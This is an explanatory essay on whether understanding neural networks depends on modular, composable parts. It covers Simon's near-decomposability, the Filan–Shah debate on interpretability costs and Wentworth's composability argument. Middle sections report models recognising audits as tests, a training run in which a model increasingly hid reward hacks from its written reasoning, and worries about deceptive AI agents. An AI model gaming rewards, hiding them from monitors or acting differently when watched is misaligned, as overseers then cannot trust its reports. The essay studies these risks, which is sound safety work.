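# Does understanding a neural network depend on its being built from separable parts?

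## What do modular, composable and interpretable mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Their developers design the training but do not decide what any particular weight will do. In most other complicated machines, engineers decide what each part will do. An engineer who wants to understand a jet engine can take it apart into a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, because other engineers gave each part a job and wrote it down.

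Researchers disagree about whether a trained network has parts in that sense, and about whether it must have them for people to understand it. The disagreement is hard to follow because different writers mean different things by "modular", "composable" and "interpretable".

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The residual stream starts as this vector, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

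Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For every token, each of several attention heads scores the tokens so far for relevance, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds information from those tokens in those proportions. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which treats each position separately and contains the neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight, sums the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which in the original transformer turns negative sums into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that input. Further weights set how strongly the activation changes each entry of the residual stream.

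Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole process as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after n layers is

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the vector for the original token and a and m are the contributions of attention and the MLP at each layer. The sum looks tidier than the computation is. Each term depends on everything that earlier layers have already added, so the contributions add up without being independent of one another. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and nudges all the weights to reduce the error, over and over.

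Developers train an ordinary network only to perform well, with no constraint meant to make its parts separable or readable. A chatbot given extra training to make it polite is still an ordinary network, because that training constrains its behavior but not its internal layout. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result.

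In research on these mechanisms, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a sentence being in French. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Ablation means switching off part of the network, or fixing it at its average value, to see which behaviours depend on it. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars.

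The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. Sharing does little harm as long as few of the features occur at the same time. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can appear even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

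A diagram of a transformer shows many parts, and Barez and colleagues count its "modular structure" among the properties that make it suitable for analysis. But Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are the wrong units to divide a network into. Neurons and heads are polysemantic, and some representations seem to span several layers. The two claims are compatible because "modular" has more than one meaning.

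### Near-decomposability

The root idea comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. His paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes an imaginary building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ considerably. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

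Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so predicting its behavior doesn't require knowing what happened in any particular cubicle next door. A square table can describe the system by listing how readily heat flows between each pair of cubicles. When the table is sorted by room, the large numbers fall into blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small quantity ε. How small ε has to be is a choice, so near-decomposability is a matter of degree.

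Once the temperature has evened out within each room, an observer can describe the building with one thermometer per room and doesn't need the ones in the cubicles. Separability also shortens the search for a solution to a problem. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone who has to get all ten right at once needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is defective and clicks whenever a single dial reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred.

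Simon suspected that complex systems without this structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because following all their interactions would exceed human powers of memory and calculation. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it only looks hierarchic because they fail to notice the rest. His suspicion also depends on the observer's limits, which have changed since 1962. A researcher can now record every activation in a network and have a computer do the calculations.

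A module, following Simon, is a group of components that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the system. It is not obvious that a transformer has any. Its layers all communicate through one residual stream, from which any layer can read whatever earlier layers have added. The architecture therefore does not keep interactions between groups of components weak, so any modules that exist must have formed during training.

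### Three senses of modularity

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) compares modularity to beauty in art, since everyone agrees that both are important but nobody can say exactly what either means. For neural networks, it helps to distinguish three meanings of modularity.

Built-in modularity is separation that a designer imposes. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, give two examples. In neural module networks, designers define components in advance and combine them differently for different tasks. In a mixture of experts, a design common in large language models, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. Anyone can identify built-in modularity from the architecture, without examining the trained weights.

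A network is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with dense connections inside each group and sparse connections between groups. A researcher can find these groups from the weights alone, much as one could find the rooms in Simon's building by sorting the table of heat flows.

Functional modularity means that different parts do different jobs, and finding it takes an experiment. The classic demonstration, from the study of brain injuries, is the double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only task A and removing part B harms only task B. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use this as their criterion. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, are more cautious, because evidence from single lesions can mislead even when it forms a double dissociation.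 They also take other features of a functional module from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, including that it responds only to its own type of input and has limited access to information elsewhere in the system.

A network can have modular wiring without its modules doing separate jobs. Béna and Goodman trained a small network with two modules, each of which received its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the task, the modules had to share about one bit of information, namely whether the two digits were both odd or both even. Each module could have specialised in its own digit, but specialisation stayed weak until the experimenters had cut almost all the connections between the modules.

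Computations can also be separate without using separate neurons. Suppose two computations use different neurons, and someone then mixes the activations so that every neuron carries part of both. Saha and colleagues point out that the computations remain as independent as before. An experimenter who ablates single neurons will damage both tasks and conclude that the network is not modular, but ablating the right patterns of activity across many neurons will reveal the double dissociation.

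### Composable properties

A property is composable if a whole has it whenever all its parts have it. Being made of steel is composable, since a bridge whose every part is steel is a steel bridge. Being light enough to carry is not, since many light parts can add up to a heavy whole. People who propose to build a trustworthy AI system from small trustworthy pieces are counting on two properties, being understood and being safe, to be composable.

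"Composable" is also used more loosely to describe parts that fit together in new combinations. One definition that Béna and Goodman cite in their early paper calls a network modular if it breaks down into "composable subnetworks that can operate independently". Making composability part of the definition of modularity obscures the possibility that cleanly separated modules, each harmless when tested alone, could still do harm through the way they interact. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that researchers understand each individual part of a neural network but do not understand the system.

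### Interpretable to whom, and for what?

Interpretability is how far people can work out, for a stated purpose, what a model computes internally. It depends on the reader and the purpose as well as the model. For example, if a bank uses a model to make lending decisions, a customer whom the bank has turned down wants to know which facts counted against her, while a regulator may want assurance that the model never uses ethnicity, even indirectly, for any applicant. The same model could be interpretable enough for the customer but not for the regulator, who is asking about every applicant.

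Several writers define interpretability relative to an audience. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a literature survey, defines it as the degree to which insights make sense given the target audience's knowledge of the domain. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), Zhou and Danks deny that interpretability is an intrinsic property of a model, because engineers, users and the people a model affects have different goals. Others emphasize purpose. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) concludes that researchers should name the audience for their findings and the decisions these could support.

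*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) takes the opposing view that interpretability depends only on a model's structure, not on anyone's knowledge of the subject. On this account, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether its constant has the true value or is set to 1. The example is a good one, since a short formula is simple no matter who reads it. But the paper also counts access to the model, published code and good documentation towards a full understanding, and these describe the reader's situation more than the model's structure.

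Compactness is not enough to make something interpretable either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. It seems best to treat simple structure as one aid to understanding, and to ask separately whether a given reader can use it.

### Modular without being legible, and the reverse

In a post on the forum LessWrong, written when she joined the AI company Anthropic, Nina Panickssery asks why a Python file is more interpretable than the compiled program a computer runs. Her answer is that interpretable code follows the traditional advice to programmers, which is to break the code into functions, make the pieces reusable, build a moderate number of layers of abstraction, and choose sensible names. The reason can't be that Python is text, because minified JavaScript, which web developers compress so that pages load faster, is also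 text, and hardly anyone can read it comfortably.

She counts all of this as modularity, but the last item is different. Functions separate the parts of a program, whereas names help a reader recognise what the parts are for. Minification largely removes the names and layout but can leave the division into functions unchanged. A function that began as monthly_interest(balance, annual_rate) might become a(b,c), with the same boundaries and the same results. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) minifies a short piece of Python, first shrinking the spacing and then replacing the names with short aliases, and warns that the replacement removes cues people need to understand what code is meant to do. Misleading names can also cause programmers to misread code at first, as *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026)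 notes, and its experiments show that language models are sensitive to names too.

The reverse case is a small transformer that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 (this "modular" has nothing to do with modules). Researchers worked out its method, which is based on Fourier transforms, even though the computation runs through all of its neurons. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a network whose method was understood only in retrospect.

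| | A reader can say how it works | A reader cannot readily say how it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Separable parts** | Well-written source code | The same code with its functions intact but its names and layout gone |
| **No separable groups of neurons** | The small network that learned modular addition | An ordinary network that nobody has explained, such as a newly trained language model |

Which row the addition network belongs in depends on what counts as a part. Someone who, like Saha and colleagues, looks for separable patterns of activity instead of separable neurons might move it up a row.

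The table shows that modularity and legibility are different properties, but it gives much weaker evidence about how often one occurs without the other in practice. A patient reader can work out what minified code does one function at a time, because the boundaries between functions survive. The addition network is tiny and has a single task, whose right answers everyone knows. Neither example settles what to expect of a model with billions of weights that writes essays and programs.

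Three claims about modular networks need separate tests. The first is that modularity is necessary for understanding, so a network without separable parts will stay opaque whatever tools researchers use. A large network without such parts would refute this if people could explain it well enough to predict its behaviour in new situations. The second is that modularity is sufficient, so anyone who understands every module understands the model. A cleanly modular network that still surprised people who had studied all its modules would be evidence against this. The third is that modular networks are more capable or safer than ordinary ones that cost as much to train, which could be true even if modularity didn't help people understand them.

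## Why try to understand a network that nobody designed to be taken apart?

If understanding really does require separable parts, researchers might do better to leave ordinary networks alone and build something more legible. The case for studying ordinary networks anyway rests on four premises:

1. The AI systems that people use are ordinary networks, and will be for some time.
2. Tests of behaviour miss some dangerous tendencies, and so does reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer.
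3. A network's internals hold evidence about why it behaves as it does.
4. Many purposes need only a partial understanding of those internals.

Few people dispute the first premise, that powerful AI systems will consist of components roughly like neural networks, with a large number of parameters. The alignment researcher Daniel Filan assumed this in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), where he argued for this kind of work. The assumption has held so far. A mixture of experts is partly designed in separate pieces, but its designers separate the experts to save computation and don't assign any expert a task. A design that is easier to understand but arrives in ten years won't help someone who has to decide whether to release a model next month.

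### What tests of behaviour miss

Filan distrusts tests because developers can only test a system on situations they can simulate. Nobody can simulate everything the chief executive of Amazon might face, and once a system is in use, other people adapt to it and try to exploit it. His strongest example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knew the primes when he wrote, so no developer could put them in a test. A model could behave well until someone published them and behave differently from then on.

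Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who replied to Filan's post, thought that training might give more assurance than this suggests. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the model learns from them. If the search is good enough, the failures it can find become unlikely. This helps with many dangers, but a searcher that cannot factor RSA-2048 will not find the failure in Filan's example.

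We also can't tell much from a high score about how a network got it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and will then generalise differently. For instance, a network that has learned to add and one that has memorised a list of sums do equally well on that list. Testing both on new sums would reveal the difference, but only because the tester knows what kind of new example to try.

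Models can also notice that someone is testing them. Anthropic audits its models in many simulated situations and reports how often a model internally treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A transcript counted if it scored at least 6, meaning the readouts from inside the model connected its awareness of the test to something concrete it did.

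cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might act better than it otherwise would, which would make the audit too flattering, or it might make the same choice for a different reason. We therefore can't conclude that 43% of the audit is worthless. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among the limitations that awareness of testing may be more common, and its models better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

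### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is much easier to read than activations, and if it faithfully recorded how the model reached its answer, there would be less need to study the internals.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This was good news for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, because a model that cannot choose what it writes there will find it hard to hide a plan. But control varies between developers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark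 for measuring control did not exist yet.

Google has since published evidence of how training can make written reasoning misleading. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalized reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a shortcut that the designers did not intend. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon or its training. In the passage that Cheng quotes, the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who searched the reasoning for those words would have thought hacking was declining when it was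 increasing.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (36.4 × 1.26 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while hacks that the model did mention fell by only about a tenth. A careful reader could therefore still see most hacks at the end. In a similar Google run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model leave more hacks unmentioned. This is one small run, and the simple remedy is not to penalise the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

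OpenAI's later findings are harder to act on, because they concern things that developers want to do. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, used two indirect measures of how well an overseer could monitor a model through its reasoning. One was how much the model could do without writing any reasoning, since a model that can solve a problem silently need not reveal how. The other was how much control the model had over its written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more silently, and so could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase control over written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, and a model that can reason silently may not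 do so. Even so, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, a notable change from its tone eight months earlier.

### What the internals can add

A test of behaviour shows what a model did. Someone with access to the internals can also learn what the behaviour depended on by intervening, for example by ablating a component and checking whether the behaviour goes away. Anthropic got its figures on test awareness from inside its models, and could not have got them by reading the final answers. But if a tool gives an internal state the wrong label, every conclusion that rests on that label is wrong too.

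In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie and Bushnaq (2023) publicly debated how good the tools could become. Segerie doubted that anyone would catch a deceptive model by inspecting it, because deception might be spread so widely through a model that no part of it is deceptive. He also pointed to one of the best-known circuits in the field, which helps the small language model GPT-2 decide whether a sentence should end with "John" or "Mary". Its description is already huge, he said, and still doesn't account for all of the model's performance on that one choice. Meanwhile, other researchers had found a way, without interpretability, to monitor whether the AI system Cicero was lying.

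Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, conceded much of this. The only reverse engineering he would call probably right was of the small network that learned modular addition, and he said that interpretability had basically no practical use at the time. He blamed the choice of units. Someone who recorded every transistor in a laptop to work out what it was running would get nowhere by asking which transistor belongs to the web browser. They would first need to translate the transistors' states back into something like program code, and then they could study the browser and its subroutines one at a time. In 2023, Bushnaq predicted that a similar translation exists for neural networks. If he is right, the evidence could be in the network long before anyone can read it.

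How much of a network researchers need to understand depends on their purpose. They can show that a model has a dangerous mechanism by finding one, but to show that it has none, they have to rule out every place where one could be. Partial understanding is therefore much better for detecting danger than for ruling it out. It also serves more modest aims, such as explaining a particular mistake. In its *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Filan wanted to be able to rule out dangerous mechanisms, and Shah disagreed with him most on this point.

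### Filan, Shah and the price of understanding

Filan proposed that developers use their understanding of a model to decide whether to release it. They would inspect it to determine whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try, and hold it back if the answer was worrying. He didn't favour any particular design for a safe AI system, and this inspection would work on any model produced by training broadly like today's. It had to give the right answer the first time, without anyone having to see the model do harm. He thought testing gradually stronger systems would not be enough, because a small increase in ability might bring a large increase in danger.

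The filter also needs a theory of what to look for. Filan wanted to define things like beliefs and preferences in terms of facts a developer can check before running the system, but he admitted that nobody had satisfactory definitions. He also admitted that extracting the necessary information from a typical network might take an unreasonable amount of computing time. When a reader asked how complete the filter could be, he imagined tools that returned "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", but it was an open question how often they would have to return "don't know".

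Shah agreed that more people should analyse networks, but he did not believe this was how the world would avoid a catastrophe. His first objection was cost. He thought that in the best case networks would turn out nicely modular, and the work of understanding them would grow in proportion to their size. He expected it to grow faster, because modules that make sense to humans might be hard to identify even where they exist. He wrote that even in the best case, a model people understood might cost 100 times as much as one they didn't, and that developers would not pay that much.

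Filan thought 100 was too high. Shah answered that he had "pulled a number out of nowhere" and that an estimate from existing work would be far higher. Training a network to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years on understanding one such network. At $250,000 per person-year, that makes

10 × $250,000 = $2.5 million, and $2.5 million ÷ $50 = 50,000.

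Shah listed reasons to lower the figure. Counting the researchers' own time as part of the training cost might halve it, and so might counting the cost of tuning the training settings. Including the cost of collecting data might divide it by ten. Together, these adjustments would lower the ratio to about 1,250. Without them, a training run that cost $100 million would require $5 trillion of study.

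Filan had two answers. The first was that pioneers pay more than their successors, who already know what to look for. The second was that training costs grow faster than networks do. He took a rough rule from a paper on language models, in which the error falls as C^−0.05 when computing cost C is the limit, and as N^−0.08 when the number of parameters N is the limit. Setting the two equal gives

C ∝ N^1.6.

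If the cost of studying a network grows only in proportion to N, the ratio of study cost to training cost shrinks as N^−0.6. For a network a thousand times larger, the ratio would be about 63 times smaller, falling from 50,000 to roughly 800. Shah accepted the estimate of training cost as reasonable, but he still doubted the assumption on which the whole calculation depends, that the cost of study would grow so slowly.

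Shah also said that despite his training in computer science, he did not understand mechanistically how a laptop works, even though engineers had designed it to make sense to people. Filan replied that only the makers need to understand it, and that none of them has to understand all of it, as long as someone understands each intermediate subsystem and how the subsystems combine. Another commenter added that laptops "did not fall out of the sky one day" and that engineers had come to understand them over years of gradual development.

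Shah turned this into an objection. He agreed that developers could understand a network as a manufacturer understands its laptop if they built small modules, understood each one and assembled them into larger ones. But they would fall behind competitors who trained everything at once. If they trained the whole network at once, with some pressure towards modularity, they would be like people who had never made a laptop and had one fall out of the sky. (Whether such pressure makes a network easier to understand has to be tested by experiment.) As a compromise, he suggested training a moderately capable network all at once, studying its modules, and then using them in training a more capable one.

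Shah also worried about what would happen after the modules were found. Descriptions of modules leave things out, as software bugs show, and some of what they leave out could be dangerous. Filan proposed retraining each module to fit its description better, hoping that any remaining errors would be unrelated to each other and would make the system perform worse instead of causing a disaster. Shah guessed that this would not work well, because there may be no good descriptions that leave nothing out. He also expected the work to get harder once models used concepts that people lack, or worked on unfamiliar inputs such as DNA. Filan agreed about the concepts, but added that people could at least reuse them after learning them.

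Shah and Filan disagreed most deeply about what problem to solve. Shah thought that anyone who has to judge whether an arbitrary model is deceptive has "already lost", and that it would be better to design the training so that deception never develops. He listed other ways to prevent a catastrophe, including laws against building powerful AI, batteries of safety tests, and methods for training AI systems to have the right aims. He found each of them more plausible than Filan's filter, but thought research like Filan's would make several of them more effective. Filan asked how it could, if understanding was as hard to achieve as Shah expected. Shah replied that a law could forbid large models that their developers do not understand, and that a demonstration that a model is deceptive would persuade more people if researchers could show the mechanism. Filan accepted most of this but thought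 the law would be unattractive as long as understanding remained very expensive.

Shah is probably right that nobody should plan to rely on certifying arbitrary models. But some people, such as regulators and business customers, have to judge models whose training they did not control. Developers who follow Shah's advice also need to find out whether their training worked, and Filan expected them to use transparency for this. The cost estimates are for a more or less complete account of a network, so they are little guide to the cost of a narrower answer, such as whether a model suspected that it was taking a test.

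### What AI agents do to the estimate

Almost all of Shah's $2.5 million went on salaries, and AI agents can now do some of that work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, $2.5 million would buy 62.5 billion tokens, or about three million for each hour of work the same money would buy from people paid $250,000 a year. The tokens the agents read would cost extra, but human time need no longer be the main expense for anyone who wants to run a hundred thousand ablations and write up each one.

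Using more tokens does not guarantee more understanding, though. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Some interpretability questions have checkable answers, such as whether an explanation predicts what an ablation will do. It is harder to check whether an explanation has missed something important. Overall research speed has also increased much less than one might expect from the token price. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research and development within Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If interpretability sped up by a factor of 1.9 and nothing else changed, a ratio of 50,000 would fall to about 26,000.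 Faster research also brings new models sooner, which leaves less time to study each one.

Using AI agents in this way would break one of Filan's conditions. He wanted trusted algorithms to do the analysis, and ruled out machine learning systems unless people had already made them transparent and verified them. An agent that might deceive its overseers is a poor judge of whether another model does. Filan allowed each verified system to help check the next, but people would have to verify the first one without such help. So agents have made interpretability research much easier for people who are willing to trust them, but they help less when someone wants the assurance Filan had in mind.

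### Why not build an interpretable model instead?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. She objected to fitting a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and offering it as an explanation. Unless the imitation is perfect, in which case nobody needs the original, it is wrong about some cases, which could include a prisoner's. She also denied that a model has to be opaque to be accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to predict reoffending, was about as accurate as a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences.

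For decisions like these, her case is strong. Her argument about imitations doesn't apply directly to studying a network's own weights and activations, although an account of those can be unfaithful too. The larger difficulty is whether interpretable models can do what ordinary networks do. Filan had cited a paper's argument that many different models perform about equally well on a given task, so some of them should be interpretable. Shah replied that this was like expecting to find short NBA players because there are many NBA players. Filan had also cited a paper on training networks so that small decision trees could represent them. On its most demanding task, recognising a type of speech sound, the neural network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Shah agreed with Rudin about simple tasks but thought her conclusion did not apply to recognising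 images or speech, let alone to general-purpose AI.

Segerie has a more ambitious version of the same idea. A software engineer who finds a bug in code she doesn't understand may do better to rewrite that part from scratch. Segerie thinks it would likewise be easier to use language models to help write a program that does what GPT-4 does than to reverse engineer GPT-4. Bushnaq answered that people knew how to store facts in a database by 2005 but still could not write a program that could hold a conversation. He concluded that language models must contain algorithms nobody knows how to write, and that studying the models is a way to discover them. AI systems have become far better at programming since that debate, which strengthens Segerie's case, but someone would also need to understand the programs that AI systems write.

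### Do complex systems have simple mechanisms?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader objection in their May 2025 article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that complex systems are often hard to reduce to simple mechanisms, and that a model that takes up an enormous amount of storage may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended working from the top down instead, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something a person cares about.

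Bushnaq argued that, according to learning theory, whatever GPT-3 is computing must have a description shorter than its list of weights. A polynomial with as many parameters as GPT-3, 175 billion, fitted to the same text, would do terribly on anything new because it would amount to a table of the answers it had seen. GPT-3, however, copes with new text. Segerie objected that some skills, such as chess endgames, may consist of memorised cases and have no short description. Bushnaq agreed, but said that stored facts are easy to set aside, much as one can understand a program without reading everything on the hard disk. The difficult part, in his view, is understanding how the network selects which facts to look up and when.

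This argument doesn't show that people could understand the shorter description. A description can be much shorter than 175 billion numbers and still be far too long for anyone to read, and even a short one may not divide into parts that people can study separately.

The top-down study that Hendrycks and Hiscott propose also depends on the network having some structure. A forecaster can ignore individual molecules because temperature and pressure summarise what matters about them, just as one thermometer per room is enough in Simon's building once the heat has evened out. Top-down study of a neural network will work only if similar summaries exist for the network. Researchers would have to look for them in its activations, so the objection applies to one way of studying the internals of ordinary networks and doesn't weaken the case for studying them.

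## If every part is understood, is the whole understood?

To make the effort of understanding a network manageable, Filan proposed dividing the work so that someone understands each subsystem and someone understands how they combine. This is easy only if understanding is composable.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it isn't. He knows how a transistor works: a high voltage at one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between the other two. He knows how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how to write machine code for that processor, and how to write a compiler that turns a language like Python into machine code. He can also write the Python program that trains a neural network. So he understands the pieces at the lowest level and how they connect, yet he doesn't know what is going on inside the trained network. (He makes parallel arguments about harmless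 tools and well-intentioned agents.)

Wentworth's single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that understanding every part of a system always means understanding the whole. It holds even if the trained weights, which nobody chose, count as parts. There is little to know about a single weight beyond its value and the units it connects, and he could look those up. He would still lack an account of what billions of weights do together.

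Wentworth's argument doesn't show that understanding the parts never leads to understanding the whole. Transistors are also an odd choice of part, since nobody proposes to explain a network one transistor at a time. A more realistic proposal is to hire ten thousand researchers and give each one a small circuit. Wentworth thinks this has the same problem, because smaller pieces are easier to understand but leave more of the difficult work to whoever combines them. He could watch every logic gate while a program ran and confirm that none did anything suspicious, but this would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously.

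### Why interfaces matter

One reader replied that people who want to build AI from small, checkable pieces believe engineers can choose an arrangement that people understand, as they already do for enormously complicated systems, not that any arrangement will do. On this view, the remaining work is mostly organising a large enough engineering project. The reader was more worried that an equally powerful system that nobody understands might be much easier to build. Another reader doubted that people understand existing systems so well, since they know them in outline but not well enough to give solid guarantees. Both readers can be right, because an outline may be enough to repair a database but not to promise that it will never lose a record.

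Wentworth agreed with a third reader, who suggested that a large collection of parts can be safe if the interfaces between them are good and produce few strange interactions. An interface is the agreed form in which parts exchange information. For instance, a programmer can use a sorting function knowing only that it takes a list and returns the same items in order, so someone could rewrite its code without the programmer needing to know.

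This makes interfaces at least as important to understand as parts, but the parts still matter. Someone has to check that the function sorts every list it will receive and does nothing else. A function that sorted the list and also deleted a file would still return exactly what its interface describes. With good interfaces, people know which facts about each part to check, and can ignore the rest when they reason about the whole.

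Even human-written software can lack good interfaces. The MySQL database contains a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs during almost every search. In a transformer, nobody specified what each layer may write to the residual stream or which later layers may read it. If training has produced consistent formats, researchers have to discover them.

### A modular chip that resisted analysis

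A microprocessor has well-defined interfaces. Engineers have a name for each module and know how its outputs depend on its inputs. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods could recover this understanding. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip started up one of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

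"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game. The transistors involved belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, but someone relying on double dissociations might wrongly conclude that the chip has one part for Donkey Kong and another for Space Invaders.

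Other methods found real patterns that explained little:

- The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although those transistors had no direct connection to it.
- The average activity of different regions had rhythms like those in a brain, but they were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of which regions influence which found that the registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator, another store for numbers. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
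- Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

The chip's modularity did not help much, because even when a device has clean modules, an experimenter's measurements can fail to line up with them. A single transistor is only a small part of a module, and starting a game uses many modules at once. When Jonas and Kording tested which regions influenced which, they did record from regions that matched real subcircuits. This gave them a rough picture of the influences, but not what any region computed. Their own standard for understanding a part was much higher. It required describing the part's inputs, outputs and the steps between them accurately enough that a synthetic version could replace it.

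They also pointed out that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who study neural networks can come close to this by choosing inputs that isolate one task, so the chip experiment doesn't show that their methods must fail. But it is a good reason to distrust conclusions about a component's function that rest only on which behaviours disappear without it.

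### How quickly small errors add up

Suppose researchers have divided a network into 50 parts and described each one, and each description has a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 descriptions are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

For a 98% chance that all of them are right, each would need to be right about 99.96% of the time.

This result depends on the descriptions failing independently. If all 50 descriptions fail in the same cases, they are all right 98% of the time. If no two ever fail together, the failures cover 50 × 2% = 100% of cases, so all 50 are never right at once. Someone who knows only that each description is right 98% of the time can therefore conclude only that all 50 are right at once between 0% and 98% of the time.

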